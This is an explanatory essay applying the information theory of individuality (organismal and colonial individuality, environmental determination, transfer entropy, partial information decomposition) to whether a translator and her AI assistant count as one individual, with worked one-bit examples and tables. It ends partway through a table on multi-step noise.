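# Whether a Human and an AI System Can Count as One Individual, Judged by Information Flow from Past to Future

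## The question and the information measures it needs

In biology an individual is one unit of life, such as a rabbit or a bacterium. Biologists have no agreed test for where one unit ends and the next begins, and many cases are unclear. A lichen is a fungus with algae or bacteria living inside it, and a human body holds roughly as many microbial cells as human ones. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) proposed that an individual is an aggregate (any set of variables treated as a single candidate system) that carries information from its own past into its own future. This definition ignores skin, membranes and genes and does not require living tissue, so a person and an AI system could in principle satisfy it together. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, concluded from a simulation that a modelled pair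 does.

Suppose a translator works with an AI assistant every day. She pastes in a paragraph, the assistant proposes a translation, and her next request depends on that reply. The assistant also keeps notes on her chosen glossary, the sentence rhythms she dislikes, and the books she has under contract. After some months, her prompts are short because the notes supply the rest, and she has learned which phrasings get good replies.

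An information-based test of whether the translator and the assistant are one individual measures how well their combined present state predicts their combined state a moment later, and how much of that prediction could be made from either of them alone or from their surroundings. Frequent contact is not enough, since colleagues exchange messages all day and remain two people. Dependence is not enough either, since the translator depends on her dictionary without forming one individual with it.

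### Four senses of "individual"

An organism is a living body, physically separate from its surroundings, and the translator is one whatever software she uses. A unit of natural selection is an entity whose traits affect how many descendants it leaves. On some accounts this includes a whole ant colony, though most of its workers never reproduce. A conscious subject has experiences of its own. When the test is information flow, "individual" means only an aggregate that persists by carrying information forward, which may be none of these things.

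Something can easily be an individual in one sense but not in another. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* reports that Krakauer would count companies, cities and even theories as informational individuals, and few people think that a theory is an organism or has experiences. However, *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if consciousness depends on being a self-maintaining individual, then an informational definition weakens the assumption that such an individual must be biological. That argument depends mostly on its opening condition. A translator and an assistant could pass the information test without anyone having shown that they share a mind.

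### States and entropy

Measuring what a system carries forward requires first specifying which variables belong to it. The state of a system, S, is the values of all its variables now, and the next state, S', is their values one time step later. For the translator (H, for human), the variables might include the book she is working on and the terms she has settled on. For the assistant (M, for machine), they would include its notes and the text of the current conversation. Everything else, such as her editor and her deadlines, is the environment, E. A time step could be one exchange of prompt and reply, or one working day.

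The present seldom fixes the next state exactly. Krakauer and colleagues therefore describe the change from one step to the next by a table of probabilities. For every present state s of the system and e of the environment, the table gives the chance of each possible next state s':

p(s' | s, e), where the chances of all the s' add up to 1.

The environment has a table of the same kind, since the system can affect it in turn.

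Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before looking at it. The formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over every value x that X can take. (With a bracket after it, H means entropy; alone, it means the human.) The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. A useful way to read the number is as the rough count of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that one needs, on average, to pin down the value. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, compares two dice. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.59 bits. A loaded die that shows a two in two thirds of all throws has only about 1.7, because "is it a two?" is usually the last question one has to ask.

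Entropy does not depend on what the values mean. A bit about the translator's choice of font counts as much as a bit about her political convictions, and the same is true of any measure built from entropies.

The joint entropy H(X,Y) of two variables uses the same formula, applied to the probabilities of pairs of values. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known.

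### Mutual information and a noisy bit

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing X removes from the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy of either one. It is also symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X. If X is a system's present state and Y is its next state, mutual information measures how much information the system carries forward.

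Suppose that the translator has two books under contract and that a single bit records which one she is working on. Each is equally likely on any given day, and overnight there is a 10 per cent chance that she switches. In the language of communication engineering, this is a fair bit that the system copies to the next step with a 10 per cent error rate. Tomorrow's book has an entropy of 1 bit for anyone who knows nothing about today. For someone who knows today's book, what remains is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side a tenth of the time. The entropy of a biased coin is

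h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and h(0.1) comes to 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The bit therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits from one day to the next.

An error rate of only a tenth removes almost half of the information, and the loss grows over longer intervals. After two days the chance of finding her on the other book is 18 per cent, and today's bit provides 0.320 bits of information about the day after tomorrow. Over ten days it provides less than a hundredth of a bit. Whether the system looks persistent therefore depends on the time step, and Krakauer and colleagues warn that regularities are hard to see over very short or very long intervals.

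If the translator switches books every night, today's book determines tomorrow's, so the full 1 bit carries forward even though its value changes every day. Information carries forward because the past determines the future, whether or not the two are alike.

The opposite case is a translator who only ever has one book. Her bit never varies, so its entropy is zero, and it carries no information because there was no uncertainty for the past to remove. This is less intuitive, since an unchanging thing seems like the best example of persistence. A high value needs both variety and predictability. Bryant, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying concepts in information-theoretic time-series analysis*, make the same observation about active information storage, a closely related measure of how much information a system's past provides about its next value.

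### An ensemble of histories

All of these probabilities describe an ensemble, the whole range of histories that a system could have had, each with its chance of occurring. Bryant and colleagues distinguish the process, which is the ensemble, from a realization, which is the one sequence of values that somebody recorded. To infer the process from a realization, researchers usually assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that one history, if it runs long enough, passes through the possible states in the same proportions as the ensemble.

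The assumption can fail badly for the kind of memory an assistant keeps. Suppose a thousand translators each toss a coin in January to choose one of two books and never switch. Across the thousand, today's book is uncertain by 1 bit and predicts tomorrow's perfectly, so it carries 1 bit forward. Someone who follows only one translator sees a value that never changes and calculates zero bits. Both calculations are right for their own ensembles. Similarly, an assistant's note of its translator's native language adds nothing to what that pair carries forward, because it is constant within the pair, but it adds bits in an ensemble of translators with different native languages. A claim that a pair carries a given number of bits forward is therefore incomplete without a statement of which other histories the pair could have had.

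Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, measures single histories directly in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces one pattern from another, so a single pattern has a value without any probabilities. Krakauer and colleagues use different quantities, which may disagree with this one about a particular object.

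### Adding a third variable

With a human, an AI system and an environment in play, two variables are too few. Conditional mutual information is what X tells about Y for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

The chain rule then splits what two sources jointly tell about Y into a part for one source and a remainder for the other:

I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X).

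Suppose that the assistant's notes record exactly which book the translator worked on today, and that she again has a 10 per cent chance of switching overnight. Her own state provides 0.531 bits of information about tomorrow's book, and so do the notes. Together they still provide only 0.531 bits, because they hold the same information. Whichever we count first contributes all 0.531 bits, and the other adds none. The chain rule fixes the total, but the split depends on the order of counting. Much of the later argument about who or what the individual is depends on the choice of order.

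Conditioning can also increase mutual information, as *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) points out. If two fair coins are tossed and Y records whether they match, the first coin alone gives no information about Y, because a match is equally likely whether it lands heads or tails. Once the second coin is known, the first determines Y and provides 1 bit. This information is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from the two coins together.

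### Transfer entropy

The copied note shows why an ordinary mutual information between the assistant today and the translator tomorrow is a poor sign of influence. It comes to 0.531 bits even if she never reads the notes. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, raised this objection in general form: a time lag does not separate information that two systems exchange from information that they share through a common history or a common input. Transfer entropy was the proposed remedy. It measures what one system's past adds to the prediction of another's next state beyond what the other's own past already supplies. With one step of memory, the transfer entropy from assistant to translator is

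T(M→H) = I(H';M|H) = Σ p(h',h,m) log₂ [ p(h'|h,m) / p(h'|h) ].

The fraction compares two forecasts of the translator's next state, one that uses both present states and one that uses hers alone. When the assistant's state adds nothing, the two forecasts agree, so the logarithm and the sum are zero. For longer memories, stretches of each system's past replace h and m. If the stretch of the translator's past is too short, her own habits can look like information from the assistant.

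The transfer entropy for the copied note is zero, as it should be. Suppose instead that the assistant picks one of the two books at random each evening and suggests it for the morning, and the translator follows the suggestion nine times out of ten. The lagged mutual information is again 0.531 bits, but the transfer entropy is now 0.531 bits as well, because the book she worked on today gives no information about the suggestion.

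Schreiber found the same contrast in a computer model, a chain of simple equations in which each site affects only the next one along. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then had 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because nothing new was passing between them. Schreiber also tried both measures on the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. The lagged mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over much of the range Schreiber examined. Schreiber added that both signals could still be responses to an outside trigger.

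That caveat applies to the translator too. Suppose her editor tosses a coin tonight to choose tomorrow's book, enters the choice in the assistant's calendar at once, and telephones her in the morning. The transfer entropy from assistant to translator is then one bit, even if she has never opened the calendar. Also conditioning on the editor's decision reduces it to zero, but only an observer who has recorded that decision can do this. Transfer entropy measures how much one system helps to predict another, and Bryant and colleagues and *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) both caution against reading it as a measure of cause.

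## An individual as an aggregate that carries its past into its future

Krakauer and colleagues developed their definition for living things that the usual tests handle badly. Biologists commonly identify an individual by its membrane, by an immune system that separates self from non-self, or by its ability to reproduce. A virus particle has genes for only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make the next virus, and the host cell supplies the rest. An active virus therefore consists largely of things the host's genes encode, yet it replicates, adapts and remains distinct from the host. Most workers in an ant colony don't reproduce, and the colony can occupy several separate places, but it persists and adapts as a whole. A microbial mat, a loose community of microbes growing in a sheet, has a more fluid boundary than any animal.

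Krakauer and colleagues infer that membranes and reproduction are how some systems hold together, and that a definition of an individual based on them will miss systems that hold together differently. They want a procedure that visitors to an unfamiliar planet could use to pick out individuals from measurements, with almost no prior idea of what life there looks like.

The theory grew out of earlier work on viruses and autonomy. The book chapter *Viral individuality and limitations of the life concept* (Krakauer and Zanotto, 2009), which the later papers date to 2006, used "autonomy" to mean the information that a system's present state provides about its next state. It called a virus active in its host a "chimerical individual", after the mythical animal made of parts of other animals. Krakauer and colleagues circulated a first version of the full theory in 2014, and the 2020 paper revised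 it.

The theory assumes that individuality comes in degrees, that it can arise at any level of organisation, and that one individual can exist inside another, as a cell does inside a body. If the translator and her assistant turned out to be one individual, she would therefore still be an individual herself. The result would also be a number rather than a yes or no. Krakauer and colleagues treat information transmission that is "close to maximal" as evidence of individuality, but they give no threshold. The maximum is the entropy of the next state, which is 1 bit for the translator who switches books on a tenth of nights. She carries 0.531 bits, and the theory provides no way to decide whether that is enough.

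Whoever applies the test also has to choose the variables. Krakauer and colleagues expect the useful ones to be coarse and slow to change, because averaging removes noise. In the 2014 version, they note that the average density of a protein in a cell is a better guide to a gene's activity than any single measurement of the gene being read. Similarly, the book the translator is working on predicts more about tomorrow than the last key she pressed.

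### Two ways to divide one prediction

The derivation starts from everything that the present provides about the system's next state, whether it comes from the system S or from the environment E:

I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E).

The chain rule divides this total in two ways:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E).

In the first line the system gets credit for everything that its own state could have predicted, and the environment gets only what it adds. In the second line the environment gets the credit first. Krakauer and colleagues take three of these four terms as their measures:

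- A* = I(S';S), organismal individuality
- nC = I(S';E|S), environmental determination
- A = I(S';S|E), colonial individuality

The letters nC stand for "non-closure". When nC = 0, the system is informationally closed, meaning the environment adds nothing to a forecast based on the system alone. The environment may still affect the system, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect. Both lines add up to the same total, so A* + nC = A + I(S';E).

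In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Krakauer gave humans, other mammals and birds as examples of organismal individuals. His colonial examples were ant colonies and spiderwebs, because they keep some structure of their own but also depend on a scaffold, meaning outside conditions that hold an aggregate together. His example of an individual driven almost entirely by its environment was a tornado, because it dissipates when the temperature and moisture change.

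Treating nC as a kind of individuality is odd, because in 2014 the same researchers took a high nC as a sign of having picked the wrong unit. A low nC is also weak evidence of individuality. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, points out that nC can be low both in clear cases of individuals and in systems that nobody would call individuals. Suppose the translator picks her book each morning by tossing a coin that depends on nothing else. The environment then adds nothing to the forecast, so nC is zero, but her own state adds nothing either.

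nC is more useful as a check on whether something is missing from the system. Krakauer and colleagues show this by bringing in the system's previous state, S₋. If the present states of system and environment together fix the chances of S', then

nC = I(S';S₋|S) + I(S';E|S,S₋).

Neither term can be negative, so if yesterday's state improves the forecast of tomorrow beyond what today's state provides, nC must be at least as large as that improvement. Someone who has a record of only the translator can therefore tell that something outside the record matters without measuring it.

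### The exclusive-or rule

The three measures are easiest to compare on one-bit systems. In each row of this table, S is which of two equally likely books the translator is working on today. All values are in bits.

| How tomorrow's book comes about | I(S';S,E) | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps today's book, with a 10 per cent chance of switching; E is irrelevant | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
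| The same, but a calendar in E always shows today's book | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Her editor tosses a coin each night to pick the book | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Her editor tosses a coin each night, and heads means that she switches | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the exclusive-or rule, S' = S ⊕ E. Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here the books are labeled 0 and 1, and E is 1 for heads.

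The rule works like the earlier example of two coins and a record of whether they match. Neither today's book nor the coin alone provides information about tomorrow's book, so A* and I(S';E) are both 0. Together they determine it, so the total is 1 bit. Therefore, A = 1 − 0 = 1 and nC = 1 − 0 = 1.

The translator carries no information forward by the organismal measure but 1 bit, the maximum possible here, by the colonial measure. A and nC add up to 2 bits, although there is only 1 bit to predict, because both include the same synergistic bit. It is therefore a mistake to add them or to read them as separate shares.

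A biased coin shows how much A depends on what one includes in the environment. If the editor's coin lands heads only a tenth of the time, the translator switches on 10 per cent of nights, as in the first row, and A* is again 0.531. An observer who records the coin can predict her next book perfectly, which gives A = 1 and nC = 0.469. An observer who does not know about the coin would treat the switches as noise and calculate A = 0.531 and nC = 0. Recording the coin therefore nearly doubles the translator's colonial individuality, although her behaviour is the same.

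### Choosing between A* and A

The exclusive-or result looks less like a contradiction given the origin of the measures. In a 2006 working paper on quantifying autonomy, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measuring the information between successive states of a system, conditional on the history of its environment. They thought this worked well when the system cannot influence its environment, but they recommended neglecting the environment when the system fully controls it. These two cases correspond to A and A*. *Autonomy* (2008), the published version, still described the proposal as tentative.

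The table shows the reason for the rule. If the translator fills in the calendar herself, A is zero only because the regularity she put in the calendar is attributed to the calendar, so A* is the fairer measure. The translator cannot influence the editor's coin, so there the rule selects A, and A = 1 is right in the sense that her present book makes a difference to what follows however the coin lands. I think the rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a person and an AI system, who influence their surroundings without controlling them. As Bourrat objects, it also requires knowing what influences what, which the measures cannot establish.

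### Shared, unique and synergistic information

To avoid having to choose an order of counting, Krakauer and colleagues use partial information decomposition, a framework that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It splits I(S';S,E) into four terms: information shared by the system and the environment, information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, and synergistic information. The measures then have these compositions:

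A* = shared + unique to S

A = synergistic + unique to S

nC = synergistic + unique to E

I(S';E) = shared + unique to E.

A* and A both include the information unique to the system. One also includes the shared information, and the other also includes the synergistic information. In the table, the information in the first row is all unique to the system, the calendar row is all shared, the editor's choice row is all unique to the environment, and the exclusive-or row is all synergistic.

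Krakauer and colleagues read the shared term as adaptive information, because an organism that has adapted to its surroundings reflects them. They read the synergistic term as regulatory information, which exists only through ongoing interaction. Subtracting one from the other gives a fourth measure, environmental coding:

A* − A = shared − synergistic.

A high value means that the system already contains the information it needs about its surroundings, and a low value means that it has to keep interacting with them. Krakauer and colleagues compare a high value to nature dominating nurture. The difference is 0.531 for the calendar and −1 for the exclusive-or rule.

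The two versions of the theory interpret this difference differently. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues expected A* − A to be high when an individual and its environment are in a complex synergistic relationship, and suggested it as the measure for communities. But synergy reduces the difference, so a community held together by synergy would score low. The 2020 paper instead uses A for colonies, which is consistent with the math.

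### Whether a consistent finer split exists

The probabilities do not determine the four terms, because there are only three independent equations for them. Adding any amount to the shared and synergistic terms and subtracting it from both unique terms still satisfies every equation. Calculating the terms therefore requires a definition of one of them, and researchers disagree about which definition to use. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged the dispute in 2020 and said they were using the split to support intuition.

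The dispute continues. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no general consensus on the best one. Much of the argument concerns a very simple system. Suppose the translator's next state records both the book she is on today and the result of the editor's latest coin toss. If these are fair and independent bits, then A*, A and nC are all 1 and the total is 2. Three of the proposed definitions divide those 2 bits as follows.

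| Definition | Shared | Unique to S | Unique to E | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

The original definition implies that the translator contributes nothing of her own, although half of the note is a copy of her own state. Critics objected that it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. BROJA avoids this result. It is named after the initials of its five inventors, three of whom (Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay) also helped develop the theory of individuality.

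Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no definition can avoid all such drawbacks while keeping three properties of ordinary mutual information. No term may be negative. Relabelling a variable's values or reordering its parts may not change the result. The terms must also obey a chain rule for the variable being predicted, so that one can work out what two sources share about a two-part state by taking the first part and then the second.

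Their proof uses two fair coins and the exclusive-or rule, and it is easy to restate in terms of the example. The editor's coin again decides whether the translator switches books, and the translator also records today's book in a diary. Her next state has two parts, tomorrow's book and the diary entry. How much information about this state do her present book and the coin share?

The coin provides no information about the diary entry, so the two sources share none about it. Someone who has read the entry already knows her present book, so that book provides no further information about tomorrow's book that it could share with the coin, and the total is 0 bits.

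If we start with tomorrow's book instead, the two sources again share no information about it, because neither alone provides any. Once tomorrow's book is known, however, the coin reveals today's book, so each source alone determines the diary entry, and they share 1 bit about it. The total is now 1 bit, although the state is the same and only the order of its parts has changed.

Any definition must therefore give up at least one of these properties. BROJA lacks the chain rule, which is awkward for a human and an AI system because their next state has two parts, and we would like to calculate the information shared about the human's part and then about the AI system's. The shared-exclusions definition keeps the chain rule but allows negative terms. For example, it assigns −0.585 bits of shared information to the plain exclusive-or rule.

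Matthias and colleagues give a meaning to a negative amount of shared information. Suppose that S and E are both 0, so that S' is also 0 under the exclusive-or rule, and that one observer sees S while another sees E. Each can conclude that at least one of the two values is 0, and this is all they know in common. It rules out only the case where both are 1. Only one of the three remaining cases gives S' = 0, so the probability of the actual outcome falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The common knowledge is therefore misleading, and the shared information is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. Each source also provides 0.585 bits of unique information, and another 0.415 bits are synergistic, which brings the total to 1 bit. So the claim that the exclusive-or rule is entirely synergistic holds for every definition without negative terms, but not for every definition that researchers use.

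Treating the human, the AI system and the environment as three separate sources raises further problems. BROJA works only for two sources. Matthias and colleagues also show that for three or more sources, a definition whose terms are never negative and don't change under relabelling must sometimes give a positive value for the information that independent sources share about a state that merely copies them. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) adds that, in standard decompositions, two three-source systems can have the same value for every term and still differ in their total information.

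None of this affects A*, A, nC or A* − A, because they depend only on ordinary mutual information. Raising the shared and synergistic terms by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them, so environmental coding is −1 for the exclusive-or rule under every definition whose terms sum to the total mutual information. Bourrat omits the finer split because there is no consensus on how to define it.

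The most serious loss is the information unique to the system, which Krakauer and colleagues describe as information that the system maintains. Because A* and A both include it, it would be the natural way to settle cases where the two measures differ. If no term is negative, its upper limit is the smaller of A* and A, and its lower limit is the larger of A* − I(S';E) and zero. For the exclusive-or rule both limits are 0, so the unique information must be 0. For the two-part note the limits are 0 and 1, so its value depends entirely on the definition chosen.

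### A model with two units

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the measures with a model in which the system and the environment each have two possible values, −1 and +1. Both update at the same moment. The chance that the system's next value is +1 is

p(S' = +1 | s, e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(δ + αs + βe + γse))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant bias δ is set to zero here. A positive α makes the system tend to repeat its own last value, and a positive β makes it tend to follow the environment. γ multiplies the product se, which is +1 when the two values match and −1 when they differ, so it produces behaviour like the exclusive-or rule. An α of about 1.1, with β and γ at zero, reproduces the translator who switches books one night in ten.

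In one version, the environment is random, like a new coin toss at every step. The table gives the formula's values when α = 1 and β = 0.

| γ | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.724 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

When γ is zero, the two measures of individuality agree because all the information is unique to the system. As γ rises, A* disappears, while A and nC converge and then approach 1. Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern over a wide range of α and β. Organismal individuality survived a high γ only where α was also high. Colonial individuality was clearest where α and β were low, since most of the persistence then came from the interaction of system and environment. A and nC became almost indistinguishable, which makes it hard to tell a colonial individual from a system driven by its environment,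 at least when synergy dominates.

In the other version, the environment has a memory of its own and repeats its last value about 98 per cent of the time. A system with no memory, where α and γ are zero and β = 2, follows the environment with an error rate of about 2 per cent. In a random environment, its A* is 0 and its nC is 0.870. In the environment with memory, A* rises to 0.705 and nC falls to 0.165, while A is zero in both. The system is the same in both cases, but in the environment with memory its present value resembles the environment's. Since that environment seldom changes, the system's value is a good predictor of its own next value.

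Krakauer and colleagues describe this change as adaptation, because information that used to flow in from the environment is now internal to the system. That description fits an animal whose body reflects a stable climate, but it fits less well for a unit that copies its surroundings and retains nothing. Such a unit can still have a high A* if its surroundings are stable, as a weathervane would in a steady wind. A high A* alone is therefore weak evidence that the system is doing anything to preserve itself.

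### Why a hard disk is not the perfect individual

A hard disk in a drawer seems to satisfy the definition better than any animal. Each bit on the disk stays the same from one moment to the next, so A*, measured across many such disks with different contents, equals the entropy of those contents, the highest value possible, and nC is zero. A is just as high unless the environment contains a backup, in which case A drops to zero and A* stays the same.

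Changing the ensemble does not solve the problem. A* is zero for a single disk that never changes, but most disks are in use, so their contents change. If every bit has a 1 per cent chance at each step of being replaced by a new random one, the disk still carries forward 0.955 bits for each bit of storage. This is because the measures give higher scores to systems with more memory. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short research report, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

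One could accept that a disk in a drawer is an individual, since Krakauer already counts companies and theories as informational individuals and a disk is not much stranger. But Krakauer and colleagues want to distinguish living things from other physical systems, so they add what they call the robustness requirement. They say individuals in adaptive systems tend to have mechanisms that monitor their internal states and keep deviations small, as a body does with its temperature. An individual should therefore have some ability to correct errors and preserve itself. The disk does not meet this requirement, since it persists only because nothing disturbs it.

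This requirement is reasonable, but the measures do not capture it. Consider two devices that each store one bit. The first uses a material in which the bit flips 1 per cent of the time at each step. The second keeps three copies, each of which flips just under 6 per cent of the time, and after every step it resets all three to the majority value. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies flip in the same step, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Measuring the stored bit gives A* = 0.919 for both devices, so one has to look inside them to find that only the second repairs itself.

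Requiring error correction would not by itself exclude the hard disk, because real disks store check bits alongside the data and use them to correct reading mistakes. The requirement has to mean something stronger, such as actively maintaining the conditions of one's own existence. Maxwell Ramstead, then at McGill University, made a related criticism to Quanta Magazine. Ramstead accepted the theory's starting assumptions but thought that it also needs to explain how an individual maintains its own boundary in order to separate organisms from hurricanes. Ramstead also doubted that an organism could use these measures to keep itself in existence.

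The older measure of autonomy, from Ay and colleagues, treats the disk differently because it conditions on the whole history of the environment, whereas A conditions only on the environment's present state. Everything on a disk came from outside, so someone with a complete record of what users wrote to it can predict its contents without looking at it, and its autonomy is zero. For the same reason, the older measure also excludes much of what a person has learned from others.

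This change would affect the translator's assistant more than the translator. The assistant's notes mostly record what the translator typed, and she is part of the assistant's environment, so given the full history, the assistant carries very little forward by itself. If the candidate individual is the pair, her typing is part of the system, and the same notes can count toward what the pair carries forward.

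## Where the boundary falls when the AI system is added to the human

Treating the translator and her assistant as one candidate means moving the assistant from the environment into the system. Krakauer and colleagues describe a general procedure that starts with a small system, moves variables into it from the environment, and recalculates the measures after each move. If individuality does not rise, the new variable was unnecessary. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, they see reason to believe that the larger system captures more of the individual.

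In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues use an animal as their example. Predictions of its future based only on its motor system are rather poor, and including its metabolism and behaviour improves them a great deal. The animal's skin is an obvious boundary that can be used to check the result. A person with an AI system has no such obvious boundary, so we have to judge where to draw one by how the measures change as we move it.

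### The assistant's own exposure to the world

E still stands for everything outside the pair. When the translator alone is the system, her environment consists of the assistant and E together, so her environmental determination is

nC(H) = I(H';M,E|H) = I(H';M|H) + I(H';E|H,M).

When the pair is the system, only E remains outside, but there are two next states to predict:

nC(pair) = I(H',M';E|H,M) = I(H';E|H,M) + I(M';E|H,M,H').

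Both lines contain I(H';E|H,M). Subtracting one from the other gives

nC(pair) = nC(H) − I(H';M|H) + I(M';E|H,M,H').

The term with the minus sign is the transfer entropy from the assistant to the translator, which counted as outside influence when the translator was considered alone but is internal to the pair. The term with the plus sign is the assistant's exposure to the world, measured by how much E adds to a forecast of the assistant's next state when both present states and the translator's next state are already known. The pair is more closed than the translator alone only if the transfer entropy is larger than this exposure.

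In the example of the assistant that suggests one of two books at random each evening, the translator follows the suggestion nine times out of ten. On her own she has an A* of 0 and an nC of 0.531 bits. Adding the assistant to the system raises A* to 0.531 bits, but the effect on nC depends on where the suggestions come from. If the assistant generates its own random numbers, nothing in E helps to predict the next suggestion, and nC falls to 0. If it instead takes each suggestion from a sales list that the publisher sends out the day before, the list completely determines the suggestion, and nC rises to 0.531 − 0.531 + 1 = 1 bit. The procedure therefore adds the assistant with the random number generator to the system but gives no support for adding the one with the sales list, although the translator gets the same kind of advice from both and follows it equally often. An assistant that searches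 the web, or that its developer updates without notice, is closer to the one with the list.

### Why neither measure of individuality finds an edge

The same method shows what happens to organismal individuality:

A*(pair) = I(H',M';H,M) = A*(H) + I(M';H|H') + I(H',M';M|H).

For colonial individuality, the translator's value is A(H) = I(H';H|M,E), because the assistant belongs to her environment. The pair's value is

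A(pair) = I(H',M';H,M|E) = A(H) + I(H';M|E) + I(M';H,M|E,H').

Every added term is a mutual information and so cannot be negative, which means that A* and A never fall as the system grows. This holds for any added variables, including ones that have nothing to do with the translator. Krakauer and colleagues state this problem and conclude that their measures are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They say that finding a boundary would require a penalty on the size of the system, but they do not propose one.

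The 2014 version instead had a stopping rule, to expand the system until a further addition no longer improves the prediction of its future. Krakauer and colleagues gave the example that including a second person's limbs would be unlikely to improve the prediction of the organism. That is true of the organism, but A* of the enlarged system also includes the future of the limbs, and their current position predicts their next position quite well, so A* rises. A rule that stops only when A* stops rising would therefore go on to include the second person and much of the surrounding town. Doubrovinski notes the same difficulty for patterns on a grid, where the whole grid would trivially be one individual without some further constraint.

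Requiring nC to fall as well prevents the worst of this. A stranger who tells the translator nothing cannot lower her nC, so the procedure gives no reason to include him. However, the answer then depends on where one starts. Suppose she switches books on 10 per cent of nights and the assistant's notes always show the previous day's book. She and the notes each have an A* of 0.531, but her nC is 0 and theirs is 0.469, because her present book predicts tomorrow's notes better than today's notes do. The pair has an A* of 1 and an nC of 0. Someone who starts with the notes sees A* rise and nC fall when the translator is added, and so includes her. Someone who starts with the translator sees no fall in nC and has no grounds for including the notes.

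### Excess over the parts

A more direct approach is to ask how much the pair carries forward beyond what its two members carry separately. The excess over the parts is

excess = A*(pair) − A*(H) − A*(M).

Mediano, Seth and Barrett call this quantity whole-minus-sum integrated information in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018). It comes from research on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to the information a whole generates beyond its parts, but the calculation itself doesn't involve consciousness.

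The excess is easiest to judge in systems small enough to work out by hand. In each of the five systems below, the translator and the assistant hold one bit each, and every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- **Strangers.** The translator keeps her book, and an assistant that she has never used keeps its own setting.
- **Exchange.** Each evening she takes the book that the assistant has queued for her, and the assistant queues the one that she has just put down.
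- **Copyist.** She keeps her book, and the assistant's notes copy it. The notes have had time to settle, so they already agree with her.
- **Common driver.** A contract in E fixes one book for good, and both of them follow the contract.
- **Exclusive-or.** The assistant tosses a new coin each day, and she switches books if it lands heads.

| System | A*(H) | A*(M) | A*(pair) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
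| Strangers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Exchange | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copyist | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Common driver | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strangers reach the highest A* that two bits allow, and they are perfectly closed because nothing outside them improves the forecast. They score very well as one individual on the measures for a single system, as would two rocks on different continents. So a high A* and a low nC, however extreme, cannot show that a human and an AI system belong together. Any argument that they do has to compare the pair with its parts.

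The exchange is the opposite case. Her present book alone gives no information about her next one, and the assistant's present queue alone gives none about its next one, but together they determine both. Of the five cases, this is the strongest candidate for counting as one individual.

The copyist and the common driver have identical rows, even though the translator determines the notes in the copyist case, while she and the notes have no influence on each other in the common driver case. Someone with a record of the contract can tell the two cases apart using colonial individuality, since A(pair) is 1 for the copyist and 0 for the common driver. Without that record, only an intervention can tell them apart.

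The exclusive-or system has a positive excess even though the coin has no memory and is not affected by the translator. The pair carries 1 bit that neither part carries alone. Whether that should count is debatable. The coin affects what the translator does next, but it is hard to see how a coin that retains nothing from one day to the next could be half of something that persists.

### One step or two

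All five rows describe a single time step. Over two steps, the exchange returns each book to where it started, so each member predicts its own state perfectly and the row becomes 1, 1, 2, 0, the same as the row for the strangers. The excess is now 0, although the two still swap books every evening. Over three steps, the excess is 2 again.

Noise does not remove the effect. If each transfer goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, the values in bits are these.

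| Steps | A*(H) | A*(M) | A*(pair) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.062 | 1.062 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0 |
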